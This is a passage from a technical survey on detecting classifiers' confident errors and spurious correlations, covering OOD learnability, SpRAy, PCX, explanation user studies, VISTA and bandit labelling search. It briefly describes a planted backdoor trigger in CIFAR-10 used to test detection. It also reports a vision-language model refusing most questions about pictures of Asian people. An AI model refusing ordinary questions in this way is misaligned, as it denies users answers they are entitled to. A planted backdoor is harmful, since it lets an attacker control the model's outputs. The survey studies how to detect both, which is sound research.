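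Fang and colleagues also proved that outlier detection can be impossible to learn even when normal data and outliers don't overlap. Their proof makes three assumptions. For every input, at least one of the available detectors must reject it. There must be no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. The family of detectors must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can split in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable, but it doesn't guarantee this for outlier detection. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

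They also proved that if the ordinary data can come from only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly optimal both at accepting the ordinary data and at rejecting every kind of outlier that might occur with it. Outlier images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style are a favourable case for detection.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures and work out which further assumptions make detection possible. They distinguish a weaker kind of learnability, where the sample size needed may depend on the pair of distributions, from a stronger kind, where one sample size is enough for every pair. All rows below assume no overlap.

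| Further assumption | Weaker kind | Stronger kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than a fixed distance between ordinary data and outliers | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary data lie in a region of limited size |
| A smooth density for the ordinary data or for the outliers | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary data lie in a region of limited size |
| Ordinary data that fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
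| The same, with a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

Distance-based detectors rely on the situation in the second row. White dogs meet this condition when the representation includes shape, but not in the features of the model that learned colour, where there is no gap.

These are worst-case results. Even though no algorithm works for every pair, one could still work on most real data, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this as a reason detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. For confident errors, the definition of success is a bigger limitation than the impossibility theorems, because in both papers a perfect detector accepts everything from the training distribution, including inputs the classifier gets wrong.

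### Scoring detectors on errors

Researchers can measure this limitation by counting how many of a classifier's errors a detector catches. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, whatever distribution it came from. They simulated a perfect outlier detector by using the known origin of each test image. Their tests covered two network designs and 27 sets of outliers. These sets included new classes, altered images such as blurred or brightened ones, and adversarial attacks, which are images changed slightly to make the model fail.

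In most of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on ordinary test images. It missed more with altered images and attacks. The figure for new classes depends heavily on the share of outliers in the test. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. If the test adds 10,000 images from new classes, all of which the classifier must get wrong, a perfect outlier detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test adds 100 such images, the same detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. A deployed system that rarely receives images from new classes is closer to the second case.

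A perfect outlier detector can also reject many correct predictions. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening the test images lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. If those images count as outliers, a perfect detector rejects four correct predictions for every wrong one.

The ranking of real detectors also changed when Guérin and colleagues scored them on catching errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features of each class, caught the largest share of errors, although it did not stand out at catching outliers. When they built the boxes without the training images that the classifier had got wrong, the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were errors barely changed.

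Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran a broader comparison. They objected to judging methods by the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions, because a method that makes the classifier worse can score better if the added errors are easy to spot. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. With predictions sorted from most to least trusted, this is the average of the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on. For four predictions in the order right, wrong, right, wrong, the rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the AURC is 0.33. With both errors at the end it would be 0.21. Lower is better, and a less accurate classifier is penalized for its extra errors.

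Researchers tested methods from several fields on medical images, wildlife photographs and standard datasets, under many kinds of shift, and the classifier's plain softmax confidence performed best overall. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) similarly notes that elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple softmax-based ones at detecting errors, and that no single score did best throughout a benchmark on medical images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that which detectors are competitive depends on the geometry of the classifier's features and the severity of the shift.

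Plain confidence does well in these benchmarks because they count all errors, including the many with low confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors. Eighty have lower confidence than every correct prediction, and the other 20 have the same confidence as the correct ones. Confidence separates errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Among the confident predictions, the AUROC is 0.5. A test for unknown unknowns would have to exclude every prediction with confidence at or below τ and measure how well a detector separates errors from correct predictions in the rest.

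Engineers working on automatic aircraft landing have adopted this focus on errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes outlier detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks the network's internal features and discards a prediction if the ones it normally depends on are absent. This could catch a valid-looking picture that gets a confident output without activating those features. It wouldn't catch the white dog, because the pet classifier depends on colour, and the white dog fully activates that feature.

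### A detector advertised for unknown unknowns

*Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) presents SPECTRE-G2, a detector designed specifically for unknown unknowns. It computes eight scores, including Mahalanobis distance, energy and ensemble disagreement, plus a ninth for small tables. It tests them on artificial outliers, made by extrapolating beyond pairs of training points and by adding random noise. If the best score has an AUROC of at least 0.72 on these outliers, the detector uses that score alone. Otherwise, it averages the best two.

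Ray claims in the abstract that SPECTRE-G2 beats 12 other methods on several measures, including the "confident error rate", which the paper defines as the error rate on inputs with confidence above 0.9. That rate would be close to a direct measure of unknown unknowns. But the tables report only AUROC, FPR@95 and AUPR, which measure how well the detector separates altered test sets from unaltered ones, whether or not the classifier was wrong. Ray's results therefore don't show that SPECTRE-G2 catches confident errors.

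It does fairly well as an outlier detector. It has the best AUROC on 11 of the 12 altered test sets, though often by a small margin. Ray also reports the best AUPR on 10 sets and the best FPR@95 on 9, but the tables support only 8 and 6. One of its best results was on blurred photographs, with an AUROC of 0.82 and an FPR@95 of 56%.

On Adult, a table of census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, all the methods scored close to 0.5, and SPECTRE-G2 scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Ray made two of the three altered sets by flipping some people's income labels, which left age, education and the other recorded features unchanged. A detector that sees only those features can't do better than chance on these two sets, except by luck in the sampling. This is a simpler explanation for those scores than Ray's suggestion that the data are noisy and the alterations too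 weak. A model trained on the old labels would be wrong about many of the people whose labels were flipped, even though nothing about their records would look unusual.

### Detectors can rely on the wrong features too

A detector with a high AUROC may be using a shortcut. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended gestures from the people around him. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) looked for similar behaviour in three kinds of detector. A kernel density estimator flags images that are far from the training images. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each image, and flags those it reconstructs badly. A deep one-class model flags images whose network features are far from a fixed centre.

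For each flagged image, they computed an attribution map, which scores every pixel by how much it contributed to the result. On photographs of manufactured objects, they compared the maps with the defect locations that people had marked. Their Clever Hans score is the detector's AUROC minus the similarity between the maps and the marked locations, both in percent. The table shows one case for each detector.

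| Detector | Object | AUROC | Similarity to the true location | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

One bottle had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's score came mostly from fine details near the edge. For a zipper that had come open, the deep one-class score came mostly from the border between the fabric and the white background. For a piece of wood with small holes, the kernel density score came mostly from the normal stripes of the grain.

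Kauffmann and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the structure of the detectors rather than to spurious correlations in the data. For instance, they show that the kernel density score comes close to the squared distance from the average image when distances between images are nearly equal, as they tend to be for images with many pixels. Wood grain differs from the average over the whole surface, so it can affect the score more than a hole that covers only a few pixels, and more training data would not fix this.

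Attribution maps are approximate, so a poor match doesn't prove that a detector ignored the defect. But a later study from the same group (2025) found that Clever Hans effects were widespread in unsupervised image models and significantly reduced performance under plausible changes in the data, a loss that doesn't depend on how one reads a map. A classifier and its detector could therefore both do well in testing and then both fail when something changes, such as the camera or the background.

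### Where detectors do help

Outlier detectors can still be useful. In the worked example, the detector found 36 of the 40 errors among the far outliers, and about one in five of its alarms flagged an error. The case for detectors is stronger when inputs come from new classes because, as Guérin and colleagues point out, every correct detection then also catches an error. If such inputs are common, or mistakes on them are especially dangerous, a detector may be well worth its false alarms.

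It also helps to know roughly what the outliers will be. Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google used this in 2021 for a classifier of skin conditions. Many rare conditions have too few photographs for the model to learn each one as a normal class. They trained the model with some of these conditions as known outliers, which improved its detection of other rare conditions it had never seen. This fits the hamster experiment, since rare skin conditions resemble each other more than a hamster resembles a skyscraper. However, this training doesn't help when the classifier confidently mistakes one common condition for another.

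Better representations also narrow the gap. Li and colleagues agree that larger models and more varied pretraining generally improve detection, although slowly on the hardest outliers. Kauffmann and colleagues got better results by combining detectors with different weaknesses. In the pet example, an operator could take features from a general-purpose network that distinguishes both colours and species, and use the training photographs as the reference set. The white dog might well be an outlier in those features, even though it isn't one in the classifier's own.

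Such a representation also makes many harmless inputs unusual. If it records 30 traits of a photograph, there are 435 pairs of traits, many of which will be rare in any training set. A dog in a bathtub may be as rare as a white dog, but the classifier still labels it correctly as long as the dog is black. The detector cannot identify which rare combinations lead to errors, because that depends on which traits the classifier relies on.

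## Finding biases by looking for unusual model behaviour

A reviewer can't tell which unusual inputs will fool a classifier without knowing which features it uses. Outlier-based bias detection gets this information from attribution maps or the network's internal features, and looks for inputs whose maps or features differ from the rest. If a network recognises most horses by their shape but a few by a photographer's watermark, the watermarked photographs may stand out in this comparison, even though they look like ordinary photographs of horses.

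The network usually classifies those photographs correctly because the watermark matches the correct label in the available data. It makes errors later, when the same watermark appears on a photograph of a car. This kind of search can therefore uncover the cause of an unknown unknown before one occurs.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

The standard method is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes its steps in detail.

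SpRAy starts with an attribution map for every image, usually from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. This takes the network's raw score for a label and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Neuron i in one layer gets

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the next layer, zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to it, and the inner sum runs over all the neurons that feed into j. If neuron j has a relevance of 10 and its inputs contributed 3, 1.5 and 0.5, they get 6, 3 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the score for the label.

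The next step compares the maps. SpRAy links each map h to its k nearest neighbours, and gives each link a weight that falls with distance:

sᵢⱼ = e^(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Two identical maps have a weight of 1, and very different ones have a weight near 0. The constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

SpRAy then applies spectral clustering, which finds groups of maps with strong links inside the group and weak links outside it. Write S for the table of weights and D for the diagonal matrix that holds each map's total weight. The algorithm computes

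L = I − D⁻¹S

and finds the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Suppose there are four maps, A to D. A and B have a link of weight 1, as do C and D, and there are no other links. L then has the eigenvalue 0 twice, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Reading off one number from each eigenvector, A and B both become (1, 0), while C and D both become (0, 1). Each map originally had thousands of numbers and now has two, and the groups are obvious. Real groups have some weak links between them, so the small eigenvalues are not exactly 0 and the members of a group are similar rather than identical. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then assign each map to a group.

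Finally, a person looks at some images and maps from each cluster and decides whether the network's reasons are legitimate. No algorithm can take over this step, because unusual reasoning can be sound. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outlying explanation may reflect a clinically valid strategy that the network rarely needs.

### Why explanations, and how well they scale

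Searching the network's activations directly would save the work of computing attribution maps. Anders, Weber and colleagues tested this in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), using two altered versions of CIFAR-10. In the first, they put a tiny grey patch on 10% of all images and relabelled those "airplane". This is a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger that controls the model's output. A test for outlying activations separated the patched images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. In the second, they put the same patch on 25% of the real airplanes and left the labels alone, which makes the patch an ordinary spurious correlation. The test's AUROC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance.

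A frog labelled "airplane" stands out among airplanes even without a patch, whereas an airplane with a patch still looks like an airplane. The network may also have made little use of the patch in the second version, since it could recognise those images without it, which would have left less of a bias to find. Still, the experiment shows that a method with a perfect score on planted backdoors can be useless for finding spurious correlations.

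Anders and colleagues also adapted SpRAy to ImageNet, where inspecting the clusters of all 1,000 classes by hand would be impractical. They gave each class a separability score, which is high when its clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside them. They checked 103 classes by eye: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a strong sign of a suspicious cluster. For example, they found a group of garbage truck photographs with the same watermark, and a group of stole photographs in which the network relied on the heads of mannequins. But a few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained suspicious features, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a class is free of them.

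A suspicious cluster can be less distinct than harmless ones. For the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed good examples of swimming trunks. The third showed men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them.

A test with handwritten digits shows that SpRAy can miss a bias that the network has learned. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, each on a dataset in which they had coloured 20% of the images of one digit. To see which networks had learned the shortcut, they coloured all the validation images and counted how often each network now predicted the digit that had been coloured in its training data. SpRAy separated the coloured images from the white ones for six of the ten digits. For the digit 8, the separability score was close to 0, even though the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

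### Searching inside the network

SpRAy compares pixel maps position by position, so two maps that highlight a ruler in different corners look no more alike than a map of a ruler and a map of a band-aid. The method works best for things like watermarks, which tend to be in the same place.

Anders and colleagues therefore also ran SpRAy on relevance scores from the network's inner layers. The backward pass already computes these scores, one for each neuron at each position. Keeping only each neuron's highest score discards the position, so a neuron that responds to rulers gets a high score wherever the ruler lies. Each image then has a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers that describe what the network used, and SpRAy clusters these lists instead of the pixel maps. For laptops, the pixel maps gave the most distinct clusters, but for swimming trunks the fourth layer did.

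Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, or PCX, by Dreyer and colleagues, uses the same lists but doesn't concentrate on outliers. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the images of a class as a few bell-shaped clouds:

p(r) = π₁ N(r; μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂ N(r; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here r is an image's list of relevance scores, N is a bell-shaped distribution, and πₖ is the share of images in cloud k. The centre μₖ is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at this label. A reviewer looks at a few images near each prototype and the neurons that matter most there. Because PCX also shows the most common strategies, it can reveal a bias that affects half of a class.

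One can also look for unusual neurons instead of unusual images. Relevance scores for n images and m neurons form a table with n rows and m columns. SpRAy compares the rows, but one can also compare the columns. Two neurons are then similar if the network relies on them for the same images. A small group of neurons far from all the others may respond to something unrelated to the task. Pahde and colleagues note that the local outlier factor can pick out such neurons automatically. The approach works only if the network has many redundant neurons, because otherwise every neuron would look unusual.

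DORA, by Bykov and colleagues, compares neurons without relevance scores or training data. For each neuron, it generates an image that activates the neuron strongly, feeds the image into the network and records how strongly the other neurons respond. Neurons whose images cause similar responses count as similar, and a reviewer checks the isolated ones. DORA can also use real images instead of generated ones. Either way, the reviewer has to work out what an isolated neuron responds to, which is easy if it responds to rulers but hard if it responds to a slight change in brightness.

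### What the speed costs

Suppose an operator has 50,000 photographs of animals in ten classes of 5,000. Computing the attribution maps takes about one forward and one backward pass per photograph, so one machine can cover the whole dataset. The operator runs SpRAy separately for each class, as Pahde and colleagues advise, because the clusters might otherwise reproduce the classes. If SpRAy makes 20 clusters per class and a reviewer looks at ten photographs from each cluster, the reviewer sees 2,000 photographs in total. At ten seconds per photograph, this takes under six hours, compared with 139 hours for the whole dataset.

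Suppose 25 of the horses have a watermark, and the network has learned to use it. If their maps are nearly identical to each other and unlike the rest, these horses may form their own cluster, and the reviewer will notice at once. But if the network uses the watermark alongside the horse's shape, and the maps mostly resemble those of other horses, the 25 may end up in an ordinary cluster of 250. A reviewer who looks at ten random photographs from this cluster has a 34% chance of seeing no watermark. Otherwise the reviewer will usually see one or two, which is easy to dismiss as a coincidence.

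Suppose also that 4,900 of the 5,000 sheep are standing on grass, and that the network recognises them by the grass. Attribution to the grass is then normal for this class. The 100 sheep in barns stand out, because the network has to recognise them by their bodies. A reviewer who checks only this unusual cluster finds nothing wrong, because it contains the only sheep that the network handles properly.

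The watermark can therefore go undetected because it affects too few images, and the grass because it affects too many. Either could cause the model to make confident errors in use, such as labelling a watermarked image of a cow "horse" or a goat in a meadow "sheep".

Making more clusters could help reveal the watermark, but reviewing them would take up the time the method was supposed to save. For clusters to contain 25 photographs on average, SpRAy would have to make 200 per class. Reviewing ten photographs from each cluster would mean looking at 20,000 across all classes, or 40% of the dataset. More clusters wouldn't help reveal the problem with the grass. To find that, the reviewer has to look at the typical clusters too, and has to know that grass is the wrong reason to call something a sheep.

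### Tests on medical data

Pahde and colleagues tried these methods on four medical datasets: 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Some spurious correlations were already in the data. For instance, rulers often appear beside malignant skin lesions, and pacemakers are more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The researchers added others, each to a known share of the samples in one class.

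The networks learned to use these additions. In one experiment, 20% of the melanoma photographs had a black circle around the lesion, like the view through a microscope. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset was 87% accurate on clean test photographs. When the researchers added the circle to every test photograph, accuracy fell to 28%, and the network classified 85% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma.

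The skin photographs with rulers were scattered across the map when SpRAy used pixels, but formed a clear cluster when it used relevance scores from an inner layer. The photographs with black circles formed a cluster either way, since the circles are always in about the same place.

The table shows how three methods did on six artifacts, with SpRAy applied to an inner layer. The rows involve different networks, so they don't give a strict ranking of the methods.

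| Artifact | Share of the class | SpRAy on images | Comparison of neurons | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin | 20% | Outlier | Outlier | Found |
| Added timestamp, endoscopy | 10% | Outlier | Group, but not an outlier | Found |
| Raised brightness, X-ray | 10% | Outlier | Not found | Found |
| Static noise, electrocardiogram | 50% | Group, but not an outlier | Outlier | Found |
| Insertion tube, endoscopy | Not controlled | Group, but not a clear outlier | Group, but not a clear outlier | Found |
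| Pacemaker, X-ray | Not controlled | Outlier | Outlier | Not clearly found |

The static noise was much like the grass in the invented example. It was in half of the recordings of one heart condition, so relying on it was normal behaviour for that class, and SpRAy showed the affected recordings as a large ordinary group. PCX produced a prototype for the noise that covered exactly half of the test recordings. Although the affected recordings weren't unusual, the neurons that responded to the noise did stand out from other neurons.

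Pahde and colleagues also say the timestamp was too dominant an artifact to appear as an outlier among neurons. That explanation is less convincing, because the timestamp was in only 10% of the class's images, and those images stood out clearly from the rest. Perhaps many neurons had learned to respond to it, which would make each of them less unusual.

SpRAy isolated the brightened X-rays, but no group of neurons stood out. Even when the researchers used PCX to pick out the relevant neurons, each neuron's example images didn't clearly show that brightness was what they had in common.

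Pahde and colleagues respond to such failures by pointing out that each bias they studied was found by at least one method. That is a good reason to run several methods, but they knew which biases they were looking for. If a known timestamp doesn't show up in one analysis, a researcher can try another method or layer until it does. An operator who sees nothing suspicious has no such reason to continue, and each further method produces more clusters to inspect. The result also doesn't show whether the methods would find biases that nobody had planted or already knew about. The network's features can help to find more affected images, but only after a reviewer has noticed the bias and identified a few examples.

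### When the exceptions are very rare

Some methods for correcting a biased model need to know which training images contain the shortcut and which don't. These labels rarely exist, so Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply them when one of the groups was tiny. They used four datasets of 1,000 images with two classes each:

- In Squares, the task was to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background.
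- In CelebA Smiling, the task was to recognise smiles, and the shortcut was how opaque a watermark was.
- In CelebA Blond, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was the person's gender.
- In Camelyon17, the task was to find breast cancer in tissue images, and the shortcut was a colour cast that differed between two hospitals.

Each dataset had two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut gave the right answer for 490 of the 500 images in each class and the wrong answer for the other ten. In the asymmetric version, only one class had ten such exceptions, while the other class was split evenly.

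These exceptions matter because they show where the model will fail. The network trained on symmetric Squares was 97.5% accurate on validation data with the same imbalance, but 1.8% accurate on the worst of the four groups in a balanced test set.

Delzer and Bender report the percentage of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there. The table shows these percentages converted to counts. Every class in the table has exactly ten exceptions.

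| Dataset and class | Images that SpRAy put in the rare group | True exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 11 | 9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, healthy | No usable result | – |
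| Smiling, asymmetric, smiling | No usable result | – |
| Blond, all three rare groups | No usable result | – |

SpRAy found 58 of the 70 exceptions in seven of the twelve rare groups, which is better than one might expect given that each group had only ten images among 500. It produced nothing usable for the other five groups. It did best with the simplest shortcut, background brightness, and worst with gender, which a network has to infer from many features.

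SpRAy also had difficulty with balanced groups. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy images were split evenly between the two hospitals, but SpRAy labelled only about two thirds of them correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing.

Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the attribution maps. They also had to try many settings, especially different layers, and maps that looked clear to a person didn't necessarily cluster well. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have obtained the same results.

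Poor labels also weakened the corrections that relied on them. On the symmetric smile dataset, one correction method raised the average accuracy across the four groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with the labels from SpRAy. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no such labels, reached 79.6%.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature other than the intended shortcut. A few of the Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and all of these showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by this bar instead of by colour cast. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour instead of by gender. Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because they needed labels for a particular shortcut. Someone looking for unknown biases might count them as successes, because the black bar was a spurious correlation that the researchers hadn't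 put there.

### Can people recognise a bias they don't expect?

All of these methods end with a person looking at explanations. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works when the person doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a network biased if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

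The study tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps highlight pixels. Concept scores measure how much a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance. Training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew which signal to look for, attribution maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they did much worse with the blur. If nobody names the tag as a concept, no score is computed for it, and the scores for ordinary concepts looked much the same for biased and normal networks. Attribution maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag even when the network didn't rely on it.

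The evidence on unknown signals is less clear for attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of a biased and a normal network on images without the tag, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. If the maps look alike, a user cannot notice the bias from them. On the hand X-rays, one of the four attribution methods scored 0.75, but the other three scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers' rule of thumb counts as weak similarity. Most of the maps therefore did differ, but a user normally has only one network and cannot make this comparison.

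They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for the biased classifier.

| What participants saw | Not warned about possible biases | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
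| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw explanations doubted the classifier more than those who saw only predictions, but they didn't reject it. Even with a warning, only the group with concept scores rejected it. A median of 3 means the typical participant was undecided, so the explanations had some effect, but not enough to keep a biased model out of use.

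Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a biased or a normal network. For each artifact, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks on simple drawn shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no information that it could use.

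The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, depending on the artifact and the kind of explanation. Rankings of influential training images scored highest for all three artifacts. The explanations were often informative even for images without the artifact. Given attribution maps for artifact-free images from the biased class, the second classifier was right about 84% to 90% of the time.

Cardozo and colleagues also found that the earlier similarity measure barely distinguished made-up attribution maps that were ideal for revealing a bias from maps of pure noise. Its values for the two were 0.991 and 0.996, whereas their own score was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise.

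The reply is still compatible with the user study, because the second classifier learned from 70 networks with the same artifact it later had to detect. Someone worried about an unknown bias has no such training set. The maps contain traces of the bias, but people who don't know what to look for mostly fail to use them.

Neither study tested SpRAy, which shows people groups of images instead of single explanations. Grouping could make a real difference, because a reviewer can learn little about blur from one attribution map of a blurred photograph but might detect the problem from a cluster in which every photograph is blurred. The reviewer would still have to notice the blur and suspect that the network was using it.

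### Comparing a model with its peers

Another option is to compare whole models with each other. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) does this for vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. The method needs only the models' answers, so it also works on models that outsiders can't inspect.

For each image and question, VISTA collects ten answers from every model and groups answers that mean the same thing. A model's confidence on that question is high if its ten answers mostly fall into one group. This differs from the classifier confidence used so far, because it measures how consistent a model's answers are. Divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers, P, is from the average distribution of its peers, Q. With M as the average of P and Q, the formulas are

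JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

divergence = √(JS(P, Q) / log 2)

suspicion = confidence × divergence

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and people review the cases with a suspicion score of at least 0.6.

Liao and colleagues ran VISTA on six models released in 2023 and 2024, with 1,900 combinations of image and question about ethnic groups, brands, ideologies, technology and politics. It flagged 142 of the 11,400 cases, or 1.2%. Four annotators confirmed 137 of these by majority vote, but the number of cases VISTA missed is unknown. Phi-3.5-Vision refused about 65% of the questions about pictures of Asian people, while other models answered them normally.

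In a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned three models to be negative about particular companies. VISTA detected 14 of the 15 resulting models. It also flagged 2 of 15 models with harmless fine-tuning and 1 of 15 with no fine-tuning.

A skew that most of the models share is much harder to detect, because it also shifts the average that VISTA uses for comparison. The table shows this for six models, assuming that each gives the same answer ten times, so its confidence is 1. Some models give a skewed answer, and the others all give the same fair one.

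| Models with the skew | Suspicion score of each skewed model | Suspicion score of each fair model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

With one or two skewed models, VISTA flags the skewed ones. With three, it flags all six models, and with four or five it flags only the fair ones. A reviewer who then read the answers might realise that the majority was wrong. If all six models share the skew, VISTA flags none of them, so there is nothing to review. Liao and colleagues present VISTA as a way to find anomalies in particular models, and don't claim that it detects shared biases. They also suggest that many skews come from image and text data collected from the web. Models trained on similar web data may well share those skews.

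## Searching existing data with a limited labelling budget

The methods described so far look for possible errors without collecting true labels. If an operator can pay an oracle for some labels, each label shows whether one prediction was wrong and gives some evidence about similar predictions.

In the usual setup, a model has labelled a large collection of inputs, and the operator worries about one label in particular, such as "harmless" in a hate speech filter. The pool consists of all the inputs that the model gave this label with confidence above τ. An oracle can provide true labels for up to B inputs from the pool, and the aim is to find as many unknown unknowns as possible within that budget. If errors are rare, random checks find few of them, so the operator needs a better way to choose which inputs to check.

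The search needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores, so a hospital could run it on a purchased diagnostic system without seeing the training data.

### Groups as slot machines

Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first algorithm for this problem. It sorts the pool into groups and treats the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Here each group is a machine, and each play reveals the true label of one random input from that group.

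To form the groups, the algorithm first finds features that often occur together and uses them to make a long list of simple descriptions, such as "has white fur and is on grass". It then selects descriptions one at a time until they cover the whole pool, favouring short ones whose inputs resemble each other in both features and confidence, and differ from the inputs in other groups. The model probably handled two inputs in the same way if their features and confidence scores are similar, so if one is an error, the other may be too.

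Each label brings a reward:

u(x) = 1[the model is wrong about x] − γ · cost(x)

The first term is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The cost ranges from 0 to 1, and γ, the weight on the cost, was 0.2 in the experiments. Every photograph cost 1 to label, so an error was worth 0.8 and a correct prediction −0.2. Longer texts cost more to label than shorter ones.

The search begins by labelling one input from each group. After that, it always picks the group i with the highest score:

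score(i) = average reward(i) + √(2 ln W / w(i))

Here w(i) is roughly the number of labels collected in group i, and W is the total over all groups. The second term is a bonus for groups with few labels so far.

The count is only rough because the groups shrink. Once the oracle has labelled an input, the search removes it, which changes the share of errors among the inputs that remain. Old results therefore lose weight:

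weight of a result = inputs left in the group now / inputs left just after that result

Both w(i) and the average reward use these weights. (One sentence in the paper inverts the ratio, but the formula that follows it matches the one above.) A group's results keep their full weight while the search samples other groups.

Suppose there are three groups of photographs, A with 5 and B and C with 20 each. The first three labels show errors in A and C and a correct prediction in B. The average rewards are then 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8, and every group has a bonus of √(2 ln 3) = 1.48. The next three steps might go like this:

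| Step | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.28 | 1.28 | 2.28 | A (tied with C) | Error |
| 5 | 2.03 | 1.43 | 2.43 | C | Correct |
| 6 | 2.13 | 1.56 | 1.55 | A | Not yet known |

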